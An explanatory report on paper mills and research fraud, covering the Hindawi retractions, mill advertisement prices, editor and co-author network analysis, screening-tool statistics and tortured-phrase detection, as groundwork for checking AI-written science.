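# Detecting machine-generated research fraud, and what it shows about checking AI-written science

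## How fraudulent papers are produced and how journals check research

Research fraud is publishing scientific work that did not happen as its authors describe. They may have invented data, altered images or put their names on a study they took no part in. Individual researchers have long done this, but since the 2010s businesses called paper mills have also sold fraudulent papers to order. They sell manuscripts, or author positions on them, to researchers who did not do the work. Publishers look for these papers, and so do sleuths, who are often unpaid volunteers. Both rely largely on traces, which are features of a finished paper that show how someone made it. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or data on request, leaves fewer of the familiar traces and makes a competent-looking paper much cheaper to produce.

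According to STM (2026), the trade association of academic publishers, 5.7 million articles, reviews and conference papers were published in 2024, up from 3.9 million five years earlier. Nobody knows how many are fraudulent. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 3% for biology and medicine. It also cites reports whose figures for paper mills' share of the manuscripts journals receive range from 2% to 46%.

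### What paper mills sell, and why people buy

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body whose guidelines most large publishers follow, defines a paper mill more broadly, as any person or organisation that manipulates the publication process to get articles published for financial gain. The publisher Hindawi (2023) quotes this definition in a white paper on its own problems with mills. It would include someone who writes no papers but arranges favourable reviews for a fee.

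A paper mill's basic product is a finished manuscript with the customer's name on it. Mills also sell single places in the author list, so co-authors may never have worked together, and some customers pay for citations to their earlier work. Reese Richardson, who studies scientific publishing at Northwestern University, says in Dominy's *Authorship-for-Sale* (2026) that mills also sell patents and book chapters. Prices run from a few hundred dollars to several thousand.

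According to Scancar and colleagues, mills have probably produced papers in quantity by using templates, inserting different technical terms into ready-made sentences. The resulting papers may contain reused figures, list the wrong reagents or describe experiments that nobody performed. A newer method starts from real data. *AI-Generated Scientific Papers* (Bernard, 2026), by the editor-in-chief of the neuroscience journal *eNeuro*, describes mills that download public databases, run a standard analysis and have AI write the introduction and discussion.

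People buy papers because employers and governments count publications. Richardson mentions promotion, visa applications and entry to medical school. King (2024) interviewed Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin for *Wiley close 19 journals from Hindawi takeover*. She says paper mills are interested in every kind of journal listed in Scopus or Web of Science, two large citation databases, because of how countries evaluate research. A researcher whose job depends on having a certain number of listed papers benefits from buying one even if nobody reads it.

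Retraction records are consistent with this account but don't prove it. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) analysed 46,087 retractions and found authors with Chinese affiliations on 64.8% of them, about four times their share of the same publishers' output. Oppenlaender links the pattern to pressure to publish. But retractions only cover cases that publishers chose to pursue, so the figure partly reflects where they looked.

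### From submission to retraction

An author submits a manuscript through the journal's website, naming the co-authors and often proposing reviewers. Staff check that the submission is complete and usually run software that looks for copied text. For a long time, few journals checked authors' identities. Flintoft (2024), a publishing director at Wiley, lists "minimal identity checks" for authors, reviewers and editors among the weaknesses of the industry's older way of working. Paper mills may send one manuscript to several journals at once and wait for one to accept it.

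An editor, usually an academic in the field, then decides whether the paper suits the journal and picks reviewers. Many publishers use outside databases to find reviewers, and Hindawi discovered that people involved in fraud had established themselves in those databases. Some of the databases rank reviewers partly by how many reviews they have done, so a dishonest reviewer can look reliable by reviewing a lot of papers.

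Peer review comes next. Typically two or three researchers, usually unpaid, read the manuscript and judge whether the methods suit the question, the conclusions follow and the result is new. They normally see only the finished paper. The underlying record (the raw data, code, logs and instrument files) stays with the authors unless a journal asks for it.

Peer review suits honest work. Reviewers assume that the experiment took place and check whether the authors understood it correctly, which can catch honest mistakes. But if the authors invented plausible measurements, their reasoning from those measurements can be faultless, leaving reviewers with nothing to object to. Hindawi's white paper concedes that the publisher's process relied partly on an inherited trust that academics act ethically as editors and reviewers.

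If the reviews are favourable and the authors have made any changes the editor wants, the editor accepts the paper and the journal publishes it. In much open access publishing, where anyone can read the articles for free, the authors pay a fee for each accepted paper. The publisher then earns more by accepting more papers, though a reputation for publishing bad ones can reduce its income later.

After publication, checking depends largely on readers. Many use PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on a published paper, to point out duplicated images, impossible numbers or odd references. Nothing changes unless the journal investigates, usually by asking the authors for an explanation and sometimes for their data.

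Oppenlaender distinguishes between withdrawal, correction, retraction and removal. Authors can withdraw a paper before publication. A correction fixes a minor error. A retraction is a notice that readers should not rely on a paper, which stays online with the notice attached. Removal takes the paper off the publisher's site. While an investigation continues, a journal can publish an expression of concern as a provisional warning. At the publisher MDPI, according to *Amending the Scientific Record*, the editorial board assesses each proposed retraction and the editor-in-chief decides.

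COPE's updated guidelines, summarised in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, tell journals to retract a paper when they cannot verify who wrote it. They also list paper mills as a form of fraud that warrants retraction, and say that an uncooperative author or an unfinished university inquiry should not delay a retraction notice. Delays are common. In Oppenlaender's data, the median time from publication to retraction was 558 days at Elsevier, 940 at Wiley and 1,568 at PLoS, but only 41 at IEEE, the engineering society.

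Retraction Watch, a non-profit group that reports on retractions, built the main public database of them. Crossref, which registers identifiers for scholarly papers, acquired the database in 2023. By February 2026 it held more than 63,000 retracted articles, according to the Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH, 2026). *Retraction data are still useless* (2026) puts the current yearly retraction rate at around 0.2% of articles and argues that unreliable work is vastly more common. In Oppenlaender's comparison, rates ranged from about 4 per 10,000 papers at Elsevier to 320 at Hindawi. Readers can't tell from a low rate alone whether a publisher's journals contain little unreliable work or the publisher seldom investigates.

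### The Hindawi case

Hindawi, a London-based open access publisher with more than 200 journals, accounts for the largest wave of retractions on record. In January 2021, Wiley, one of the biggest academic publishers, announced that it was buying Hindawi for $298 million (NISO, *Wiley Announces the Acquisition of Hindawi*, 2021). Hindawi's revenue in 2020 was $40 million. Publishers Weekly's *Wiley buys open access publisher for $298 million* lists Hindawi's efficient platform and low-cost infrastructure among Wiley's reasons for the purchase.

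Hindawi ran a large programme of special issues, which are collections of papers on a single theme. Guest editors from outside the company, typically unpaid, handle such issues, which makes the issues easy to manipulate, according to critics quoted in Undark's *In a Tipster's Note, a View of Science Publishing's Achilles Heel* (2023). Special issues also let a journal grow very fast. The Hindawi journal *Wireless Communications and Mobile Computing* went from 269 papers in 2019 to 1,212 in 2021 and 2,429 in roughly the first nine months of 2022, according to Wise's *What is going on in Hindawi special issues?* (2022).

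A paper mill could control a guest editor by paying a real academic or impersonating one, and then supply both the papers and the reviewers. The authors, reviewers and editor all served the same business, so none of the checks was independent of the others. Retraction Watch reported one case in which a professor edited special issues of two Hindawi journals using a former student's name and email account.

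Hindawi's investigation began in April 2022, when the chief editor of one journal raised concerns about a special issue. Staff then compared reviewer activity across all the journals. Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022) reports that they found reviews with duplicated text, reviewers who answered extremely quickly, and a few people who had done a great many reviews. That September, Hindawi announced 511 retractions in 16 journals, based only on reviewer activity. Outside investigators could not have made this case, because only the publisher held the review records.

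They had, however, been posting other evidence on PubPeer: garbled wording, irrelevant citations and suspicious email addresses. *The Hindawi Files. Part 2*, a critical history by jamesclaims, argues that several public reports showed obvious signs of mill activity before either company noticed. But according to the white paper, independent researchers noticed at around the same time as Hindawi's own staff. Either way, Hindawi did not stop publishing special issues until 14 October 2022.

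Thousands of papers now needed checking, too many for each journal's editors to investigate in the usual way, so early in 2023 Hindawi designed a procedure for mass retraction. At least two trained assessors completed a questionnaire on each paper, and a third settled disagreements. They looked for incoherent content, inappropriate citations, mismatches between the research and the data said to be available, and manipulated peer review. Each paper received a score based on their answers, and Hindawi retracted any paper that scored above a threshold. The team also used PubPeer comments collected by the pseudonymous sleuth Smut Clyde.

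Hindawi stated in its retraction notices that it could no longer vouch for the articles, which is a weaker claim than that the authors invented data. It used the same wording, deliberately short on detail, in thousands of notices, so readers could not tell how one case differed from another. Some honest authors may have lost papers this way. COPE now recommends that, before publishing retraction notices for a mass fraud, journals offer a new review to authors who had no part in it.

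In May 2023 Hindawi closed four journals that it described as "heavily compromised by paper mills". Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023) reports that by December it had retracted more than 8,000 articles that year. Wiley estimated the lost revenue at $35–40 million and said it would drop the Hindawi name, according to the same article. In May 2024 Wiley announced the closure of 19 more former Hindawi journals. A spokesperson said then that more than 11,300 papers had been retracted over two years, according to NAICU's *Flood of Fake Science Forces Multiple Journal Closures* (2024), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

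Wiley called the 19 closures normal business practice and did not attribute them to fraud. It said that some of the titles published too few articles or overlapped with stronger ones. But King notes that Web of Science had delisted 11 of the 19 the year before, and that two of the journals had over 500 retractions each. Using data from February 2026, Oppenlaender counted 11,486 Hindawi retractions. The median time from publication to retraction was 480 days, during which the papers stood in the literature as peer-reviewed research.

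Other publishers have had similar cases. Compromised peer review or paper mills accounted for 43% of the 2025 retractions covered in *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), a post on MDPI's blog.

### Generated, fabricated and unsound papers

Machine-written papers are older than today's language models. In 2005, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote SCIgen, a program that assembles random computer science papers with figures and citations, to test publishers' quality control, according to Physics Today's *More than 120 fake science papers removed from databases* (2014). Other people also used it. The French computer scientist Cyril Labbé found more than 120 computer-generated papers in over 30 conference proceedings from 2008 to 2013, most from IEEE and 16 from Springer, according to Scientific American's *Publishers Withdraw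 More than 120 Gibberish Science and Engineering Papers*. Springer confirmed that its proceedings had been peer reviewed. But Jeremy Stribling, one of SCIgen's creators, told VICE News that any computer scientist should see the nonsense within a few paragraphs, so probably nobody competent had read the papers.

A SCIgen paper is generated, fabricated and unsound, and because it has all three properties, it is easy to overlook that they are separate. A paper is generated if a machine wrote it, fabricated if it reports work or data that never existed, and unsound if its conclusions do not follow from its evidence. In the table, a paper counts as sound if its conclusions follow from the evidence it reports, even if that evidence is fabricated.

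| Example | Generated | Fabricated | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A SCIgen paper | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A mill manuscript written by hand, with invented measurements that fit its conclusion | No | Yes | No |
| A language model's account of a clinical trial that never took place, with plausible results | Yes | Yes | No |
| An honest study, written by its authors, that credits a drug with patients' recovery although it had no comparison group | No | No | Yes |
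| An automated analysis of real health data that presents a chance correlation as a cause | Yes | No | Yes |
| An AI-written mathematical proof in which a proof-checking program has confirmed every step | Yes | No | No |

Each property needs a different check. A perfect detector of machine-written text would flag the correct proof and pass the handwritten fake. A careful reviewer has a fair chance of catching the chance correlation. The same reviewer could well accept the imaginary trial, because only the underlying record would show that it had no patients.

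Bernard raises the harder case of a paper mill that runs a statistically valid analysis on real public data. Bernard argues that this is still not science, because no scientist wondered about the question or struggled with the answer. That is a reason to deny credit to whoever buys the paper, but it doesn't make the result false. Bernard admits that there is no correct answer to what *eNeuro* should do with such submissions.

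AI-written research poses the same checking problem even when nobody intends fraud. A language model can describe an analysis that its code did not carry out, or misread its own output, and the text will be as fluent as that of a correct paper. The reviewer sees the finished paper but no record of how the work was done. Reviewers also have more papers to read. Kate Travis of Retraction Watch told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that AI-generated papers were flooding journals. Honest authors will usually share their data and code on request, but someone still has to check both.

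### How to measure a screening tool

Nobody can investigate every paper, so publishers and researchers use software to flag suspicious ones for attention. A flag is not a finding of misconduct, and its value depends on four quantities, which are used in the formulas below. True positives (TP) are bad papers that the tool flags, and false negatives (FN) are bad papers it misses. False positives (FP) are good papers it flags, and true negatives (TN) are good papers it does not flag. "Bad" means whatever the tool is meant to find, such as fabricated papers.

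- Sensitivity is the share of bad papers that the tool flags: TP / (TP + FN).
- Specificity is the share of good papers that it leaves unflagged: TN / (TN + FP).
- The base rate is the share of bad papers among all papers screened: (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN).
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged papers that are in fact bad: TP / (TP + FP).

The first three determine the fourth:

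Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose a journal screens 10,000 manuscripts with a tool that has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. If 2% are bad, the low end of the range that Scancar and colleagues cite, the tool flags 180 of the 200 bad manuscripts and 980 of the 9,800 good ones. Only 180 of the 1,160 flags are right, a positive predictive value of 16%. At a journal where 46% of manuscripts are bad, the same tool flags 4,140 bad ones and 540 good ones, for a positive predictive value of 88%. An editor could reasonably treat a flag as strong evidence at the second journal but not at the first, where more than five in six flags would fall on innocent authors.

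The base rate is seldom known, and sensitivity and specificity are hard to measure because researchers need papers they already know to be good or bad. For the bad ones, they often use retraction records. These include cases like Hindawi's, where the publisher established that the publication process had failed but not whether anyone had made up the data.

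## What advertisements, prices and co-author networks show about paper mills

Many paper mills advertise publicly. They post the titles of unpublished papers on websites and social media, with a price for each place in the author list. Researchers have collected these advertisements and traced some of the papers to journals and conference proceedings. They have also searched publication records for patterns among editors, co-authors and citations that suggest trading rather than ordinary research. Most of this evidence does not depend on a paper's wording, so it is no weaker when a mill replaces clumsy text with fluent text from a language model.

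### Prices in 18,710 advertisements

*BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) describes the largest structured collection of paper mill advertisements so far. The collection covers seven businesses, which appear to operate from India, Iraq, Uzbekistan, Latvia, Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. The researchers exported three businesses' messages from Telegram and archived the websites of the other four. The 18,710 advertisements date from March 2020 to April 2026. They contain 51,812 dated prices for 20,598 positions, because a mill may advertise the same position many times.

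The median price of a first-author position on an article is $788. Later positions cost less:

| Place in the author list | Positions with a price | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,206 | $788 | $57 | $5,631 |
| Second | 4,376 | $676 | $54 | $5,068 |
| Third | 4,397 | $570 | $48 | $4,505 |
| Fourth | 2,995 | $560 | $42 | $3,379 |
| Fifth | 1,618 | $420 | $36 | $1,800 |

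The five medians add up to about $3,000, and *A scientific paper will cost you around $800* (Richardson, 2026) gives this as the probable cost of every place on a five-author paper. The Indian business asked no more than $200 for any place on an article, while the Russian one asked up to about $5,600. Richardson, Hong and Abalkina think mills set prices according to what their customers earn. Because prices vary so much between sellers, the overall median depends on which businesses are in the collection. The researchers chose these seven partly because their advertisements were easy to process, and the Russian business alone supplied nearly half of the priced places. These are asking prices, and nobody knows what customers paid.

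Four of the seven businesses never name the journal, but state which databases list it and roughly how it ranks. Scopus appears in 12,012 of the advertisements (64%), which fits Abalkina's view that mills follow the rules countries use to evaluate research. Customers apparently do not need to know where the paper will appear, as long as an employer will count it.

Mills can also post fake listings. By October 2021 the Russian business had noticed that researchers were watching its website, and it had added 17,763 fake listings, more than twice as many as the 7,907 real ones. It based the fake titles on papers that other people had already published. Anyone who mechanically matched listed titles to published papers could have accused thousands of authors who had never dealt with the mill. The researchers recognised the fakes because each had a price of zero and no working purchase button,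 and excluded them from the collection.

### Matching offers to published papers

An advertisement becomes much stronger evidence when the advertised paper is later published. Retraction Watch's *Buying a first author slot can cost you* gives an example. In March 2024 the Iraqi business offered author slots, at $350 to $600 each, on a paper about storing solar energy. It named the Springer Nature journal *Energy Systems* as the target and claimed that the paper had already passed the revision stage. That September the journal published a paper with exactly the same title.

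Abalkina had already matched titles in this way for a Russian mill. In *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021), she examined 1,009 offers and, by mid-March 2022, had linked 419 of them (42%) to 434 published papers. There were more papers than offers mainly because 14 papers were second publications in hijacked journals, which are once-legitimate journals that impostors have taken over.

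The largest study of this kind concerns conferences, which matter more than journals in parts of computer science. Abalkina, Kunešová and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Pandora's box*, collected more than 4,000 offers from over 200 social media channels and looked for the papers in proceedings published by IEEE. According to Marie Kunešová of the University of West Bohemia, in INFO.zcu's *Unscrupulous practices of paper mills*, the team spent several months searching sites such as Facebook, LinkedIn and Instagram for phrases that sellers use. A typical offer gave the paper's title, the author position for sale (the third of six, for instance) and the price. The team kept the offers aimed at conferences and used software to help find matching published papers, then had people assess the matches.

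The April 2026 version reported 1,720 matching papers in 286 IEEE proceedings. Matching papers made up 23.51% of the papers at the worst-affected conference. *Hundreds of Paper-Mill Papers Peddled in Ads Were Later Published* (Brainard, 2026) gives a later count of more than 2,000, from 4,407 titles advertised between 2021 and 2025. A press release quoted in *Schneider Shorts of 1 May 2026* (Schneider, 2026) adds 139 similar papers in proceedings from Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and other publishers.

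People need to assess the matches because mills often copy or adapt the titles of existing articles. A matching paper may be the honest original, so it helps to check that the title was offered for sale before the paper was published. Mills also change titles between sale and publication to protect their customers. According to *Research Paper Mills Scandal*, a summary on a university jobs site, 72% of the matches were exact. If so, the rest would depend on someone judging that two different titles belonged to the same paper.

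The author lists support the matches. Abalkina and colleagues found that six was the most common number of authors, that a single paper's authors often came from many institutions, and that some papers showed signs of citation manipulation. The 1,720 papers had more than 6,500 authors from 55 countries. Even if every paper had six authors, there would be only 10,320 author places, fewer than two per person, so many customers probably bought only once. A search for researchers with suspiciously long publication lists would miss them.

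A match shows that somebody offered places on a paper for sale, but not that every author paid or that the data are false. *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* (2024) points out that a lead author can do real research with colleagues and then sell extra places through a mill without telling them. Such a paper has false authorship, but it may not be generated, fabricated or unsound. A publisher still has good reason to investigate it. According to Brainard, IEEE has retracted 66 of the papers, around 3%, and is considering more screening software and closer oversight of the contractors who run conferences.

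### Editors who accept too many bad papers

Advertisements contain little information about how mills get papers accepted. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, using the journal *PLOS ONE*, which names the editor who handled each paper. The journal had published 276,956 articles since 2006 and retracted 702 of them. The researchers asked whether some of its 18,329 editors had accepted more of the retracted articles than chance would explain.

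The researchers compared each editor's record with the journal's retraction rates for the years in which the editor was active. For example, if an editor accepted 100 articles in a period when 0.25% of the journal's articles were later retracted, the expected number of retractions would be 0.25, and the probability of five or more by chance would be about six in a million. With thousands of editors, some will look suspicious by chance, so the researchers set their threshold to keep the expected share of false flags at 5%.

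This test flagged 22 editors. A similar test flagged 33 for accepting papers that later drew comments on PubPeer. The researchers then added people whose own submissions went unusually often to flagged editors. Counting each person once, the group came to 45. They made up 0.25% of the editors and handled 1.3% of the articles, but 30.2% of the retracted ones. Those figures imply that the journal retracted about 6% of the articles they accepted, against 0.2% for everyone else. Twenty-five of the 45 had also written articles that *PLOS ONE* retracted.

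Some of this concentration may come from how journals investigate. A publisher that suspects an editor will probably check everything the editor accepted, which leads to more retractions under that name. But the flagged editors also sent their own papers to one another. In one group, active in four countries between 2020 and 2023, editors sent most of their submissions to other members. The journal has retracted more than half of the articles this group accepted, citing concerns about authorship, competing interests and peer review. Richardson and colleagues cannot tell whether a commercial mill organised the group or its members were just doing each other favours.

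The same method works where a publisher gives less information. IEEE's records did not list the responsible editors in a usable form, so the researchers treated each conference as one editor. They flagged 84 conferences for retracted papers and 183 for tortured phrases, the garbled synonyms that rewording software produces. At least seven conference series had too many papers with such phrases every year they were held, for three years or more. This points to a problem with the organisers, since the authors would normally change from year to year.

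Some businesses openly advertise their access to journals. The Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA) lists journals in which it guarantees publication. Richardson and colleagues used archived copies of its website to track the list, which grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. In 2020, 39 of the listed journals were indexed in Scopus. Scopus later dropped 13 of them (33%), compared with 0.5% of all its active journals. ARDA then replaced a group of dropped journals with new ones. A business like this can therefore keep selling places in other journals after a database removes one.

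### Co-authors, shared images and citations

Buying a place in an author list also changes a researcher's network of co-authors. One measure of this is the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs among a person's co-authors who have also written a paper together. Suppose somebody buys a place on five six-author papers that have no other authors in common. The buyer has 25 co-authors, or 300 possible pairs. Only the 50 pairs who appear on the same paper have written together, so the coefficient is 50/300, or 0.17. It would be 1 for a researcher who wrote all five papers with the same five colleagues.

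A low coefficient is weak evidence on its own, because a statistician who helps many unrelated laboratories would also have one. *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* also warns that honest researchers can be connected to a suspect network through a colleague who sold places on their paper. *Beyond Retractions* (2026), which analyses a suspect network of 312 authors in 40 countries, excludes two papers with 161 and 63 authors because it was unlikely that all of those people knew one another or took part in misconduct.

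Mills don't all leave the same pattern. Some sell places on author lists to strangers around the world, while others recruit local customers, which makes the lists look more natural. Submission records can help detect both kinds. In *Patterns of Paper Mill Papers and Retraction Challenges*, Abalkina and Kleiner studied Tanu.pro, one of Europe's largest mills, which creates a new email address for each submission. The country in the address often doesn't match the country where the author works.

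Richardson and colleagues also linked papers through the images they share. Starting from reports on PubPeer, they built a network of 2,213 articles with 4,188 cases of duplication between them. Articles that shared images tended to come from the same few publishers at around the same time, as one would expect if a mill made them in batches from a common stock of pictures and placed them together. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of these articles. Generative AI does threaten this part of the network evidence, because a mill that can make a new image for every paper doesn't need to reuse old ones.

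Citations form networks as well. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) reports an analysis of 33,159 cancer articles, about 4,000 of them suspect. The suspect papers mostly cited one another. Within three years of publication, they had received 50–100% more citations than the others, but fewer people had opened them online. Scientific interest can't easily explain this pattern, but the pattern doesn't identify which authors arranged the citations.

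Generated text makes citation fraud easier to run without real people. *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (2026) describes suspect authors on the social network for researchers. They have posted several papers a month since 2022, mostly preprints with co-authors who do not seem to exist. The Scientist reports on other preprints that listed invented authors at real universities. A researcher whose work those preprints cited denied any part in the scheme. People who buy citations don't need real co-authors, but people who buy authorship need a real name on the paper, and usually a real employer, to use it for promotion, so the name stays in the record however good the text becomes.

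### How fast the number of suspect papers is growing

Richardson and colleagues compiled 32,786 suspected mill papers from experts' lists and compared their growth in number with that of other papers. A number that doubles every *T* years grows by 2^(1/*T*) − 1 each year, which gives the annual rates below.

| Type of paper | Doubling time | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected mill papers | 1.5 years | 59% |
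| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 23% |
| Papers with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 21% |
| All papers | 15.0 years | 5% |

The figure for all papers may be out of date. STM's counts up to 2024 imply a doubling time of about nine years, but suspect papers would still be growing far faster than that.

It is unclear how much of that growth comes from better detection. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that changes in detection effort could create a false trend, and that fraud may always have been common. They do have a partial check on whether detection effort explains differences between research topics. In six closely related areas of RNA biology, journals published corrections at similar rates, between 1.5% and 2.5%, which suggests that readers examined the papers about equally. Yet retraction rates ranged from about 0.1% for the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9 to a peak of around 4%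 for long noncoding RNAs, a topic that mills are thought to favour. Unequal scrutiny is therefore a poor explanation for the gap between topics. Changes in scrutiny could still explain part of the rise over time, because new detection methods can uncover many recent fraudulent papers at once.

The 1.5-year doubling time also doesn't measure the effect of language models, because the researchers projected their trends from 2020 onwards and the growth they fitted largely predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They expect journals to retract only about a quarter of suspected mill papers. Richardson told Times Higher Education's *Price of a scientific article?* (2026) that the true share is probably much lower, since the estimate leaves out undetected papers.

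### What cheap writing does to the mills' business

Singer (2025) argues in *Confronting the inevitable* that the cost of producing another fraudulent paper is falling towards zero while peer review remains expensive. An editor makes a similar point in *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, that mills used to employ people with doctorates to prepare papers and now also use AI to write them. If customers were paying mainly for the writing, prices should collapse and many customers should leave, because they could use a chatbot themselves.

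But customers need a publication, and a manuscript is only the first step. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* notes that an authorship place costs more once a journal has accepted the paper. Richardson, Hong and Abalkina cite an earlier investigation in which a mill offered an editor $3,000 for each accepted paper. Five places bring in about that much at the median prices, so this mill must have charged more or sold more places. Writing was probably a small part of its costs. Free text would let a mill like that keep a little more of its income, but it would hurt a business that sold manuscripts and left customers to get them published.

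Richardson told Times Higher Education that generative AI has not reduced demand for mills. *BuyTheBy* reports that the Russian business's newer website listed 85 paper topics in April 2024 and 491 in April 2026, which is compatible with his claim. The longer list might reflect more customers, but it might also include papers that cost almost nothing to write and that nobody has bought.

The prices do not show whether cheap AI writing is changing the trade either. The Indian business's median price for first authorship of a textbook fell from about $180 to $84 between June and December 2022, but ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period. Its prices for authorship of IEEE conference papers rose twice within about a month in mid-2024. Only the Uzbek business's advertisements run continuously from before ChatGPT to 2026, and just 332 of them include a price. A useful test would compare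 the same seller's prices for similar journals over several years, with manuscripts and accepted papers priced separately. If cheap AI writing is changing the trade, the price of a manuscript should fall much more than the price of an accepted paper.

Even a better price record would miss sales that mills arrange privately. Some of these sales come to light when a deal fails. Conference notes in Science Integrity Digest (2026) include a research integrity speaker's account of clients who went to court or complained on social media after their papers did not appear. Kunešová calls the papers her team found the tip of the iceberg.

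A researcher who generates a fraudulent paper alone, or with willing colleagues, leaves no advertisement, price or unlikely group of co-authors. If more people do this, market records will cover a smaller share of fraudulent papers, even if they remain accurate about mills. A fall in advertising could then mean either that fewer people were cheating or that more of them no longer needed to pay a mill.

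## Signs of fabrication in wording and references

A paper may contain signs of how its author wrote it even if no paper mill advertised it. Some authors copy published text and run it through a program that swaps words for synonyms, so that a journal's plagiarism software will not find the match. The program also swaps words within technical terms, and can turn "breast cancer" into "bosom peril". Sleuths have used these "tortured phrases" to find thousands of suspect papers. Language models rarely make this mistake, but they make others, such as citing papers that do not exist.

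### How rewording software produces tortured phrases

Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) named the phenomenon in *Tortured phrases*. They noticed strange wording while reading recent computer science papers and worked out which standard term each phrase had replaced. They then searched for other papers containing the same phrases and found new ones there.

| Phrase in the paper | Standard term |
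|---|---|
| counterfeit consciousness | artificial intelligence |
| profound neural organization | deep neural network |
| arbitrary timberland | random forest (a statistical method) |
| flag to clamor | signal to noise |
| gullible Bayes | naïve Bayes (another statistical method) |

To find the cause, they entered the standard terms into Spinbot, a free website that rewords text, and got the same tortured phrases back. Repeated runs turned "big data" into "enormous data" once and "huge data" another time. This shows that such software can produce the phrases, but not which program any particular author used. The errors go beyond synonyms. One paper expanded CNN, short for convolutional neural network, as Cable News Network. Another paper's reference list credits an article to W. Melody, W. Tune and W. Song, apparently because the software had reworded a surname.

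The phrases were most common in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, an Elsevier journal, where they led the researchers to other evidence. The median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 161 days in the 2018–2020 volumes to 25 days in early 2021. A paper on monitoring patients after heart valve surgery included the circuit diagram of a water leak detector. None of the 1,078 articles the researchers examined had any comments on PubPeer. By July 2021 Elsevier had issued expressions of concern for six of the journal's special issues.

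### How the Problematic Paper Screener works

Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov turned their search into a public website, which has run since February 2021 according to IRIT's *Problematic Paper Screener* (2021). IRIT is the computer science institute in Toulouse where Cabanac works. The website also looks for other problems, such as SCIgen text and citations of retracted papers. Its search for tortured phrases has five steps:

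1. People compile a list of phrases, and any user of the website can propose more. The list had 276 entries in October 2021, according to Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2022), in *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment*. It has since grown to more than 7,000.
2. Software searches for these phrases in Dimensions, a database of about 130 million scholarly publications.
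3. The website lists a paper if it contains at least five of the phrases, or one that is obviously wrong, such as "sign to clamor".
4. A person reads the paper and decides whether the phrases are really errors.
5. That person reports the problem on PubPeer, and the website links to the comment.

The third step needs a threshold because a phrase like "enormous information" can appear in a genuine paper. IRIT's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector*, updated in June 2026, lists only 3% of the papers that contain at least one tortured phrase. In January 2025, *Problematic Paper Screener* (Cabanac, 2025) reported nearly 19,000 papers with five or more. If the list is still about that long, more than 600,000 papers contain at least one, far too many for volunteers to read.

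Software cannot replace the human reader in the fourth step. Besançon (2025), in *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"*, quotes so many tortured phrases that the screener will probably flag the essay, and a reader has to recognise that it is about the problem. But reading is slow. By October 2021, users had assessed 744 of the 2,088 papers then on the website. The screener had found tortured phrases in 6,583 IEEE papers, according to Besançon, who had reported a few hundred of them on PubPeer. Most were still in the literature. Cabanac says the screener has been instrumental in more than 1,000 retractions.

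Because the screener depends on Dimensions, it mainly finds papers after publication. Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues presented an alternative at the Peer Review Congress, a conference on research into journals, in *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*. Their program applies regular expressions, search patterns that can match several forms of a phrase, directly to a manuscript's text. A publisher can run it on submissions without subscribing to Dimensions.

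They compared the program with the screener on Hindawi articles from 2020 to 2022. The program flagged 2,455 articles, and the screener had also flagged 1,948 of these. Together, the tools flagged 3,371 articles and agreed on 58% of them. The researchers then checked the top 200 results. In 100 articles, both tools had correctly found listed phrases. Another 48 were false positives caused by faulty queries and by how Dimensions indexes special characters and figures. The remaining 52 were false negatives, caused by faulty entries in the phrase list and by the program skipping figures, tables and references.

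These 200 articles were not a random sample, so the results do not give reliable values for sensitivity or specificity. "Correct" meant only that an article contained a listed phrase, so the test measured how well software matches text, not how many of the authors had committed fraud.

Both tools can find only phrases that someone has already listed. Martel, Lentschat and Labbé (2024), in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature*, looked for new ones by hiding words from a language model and having it predict them. A word the model rates as very unlikely may belong to a tortured phrase. Their best method had a sensitivity of 87% and a positive predictive value of 61%, so about four in ten of its suggestions were wrong and experts would still have to check them.

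### Why language models rarely leave these phrases

A language model generates text by calculating which words are likely to come next. Its training data includes many machine learning papers that use the term "random forest", so in a sentence about classifying data it gives "arbitrary timberland" a tiny probability. The model can reword the rest of the sentence and keep the technical term. Martel and colleagues' method also relies on such probabilities. When a model scores someone else's text, a phrase it would hardly ever produce stands out.

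Language models can still produce tortured phrases if asked. Besançon had one replace every word of an abstract with a synonym, and "certain visualization concepts" became "specific depiction notions". But an author who wants to disguise copied text has no reason to ask for that. An ordinary paraphrase is fluent and uses the right terms, and neither the phrase list nor a search for unlikely words would detect it.

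Tortured phrases should therefore have become rarer since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but no published figures appear to test this. Clausse and colleagues chose 2020–2022 because the screener flagged the most Hindawi articles in those years. A later fall at Hindawi could be due to the end of its special issues. The screener's website can group its results by year, but the years are hard to compare because the phrase list keeps growing and some publishers now use the tool to stop papers before publication. A fair comparison would apply one fixed list to the same journals every year and report the share of papers with tortured phrases.

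### Chatbot sentences left in published papers

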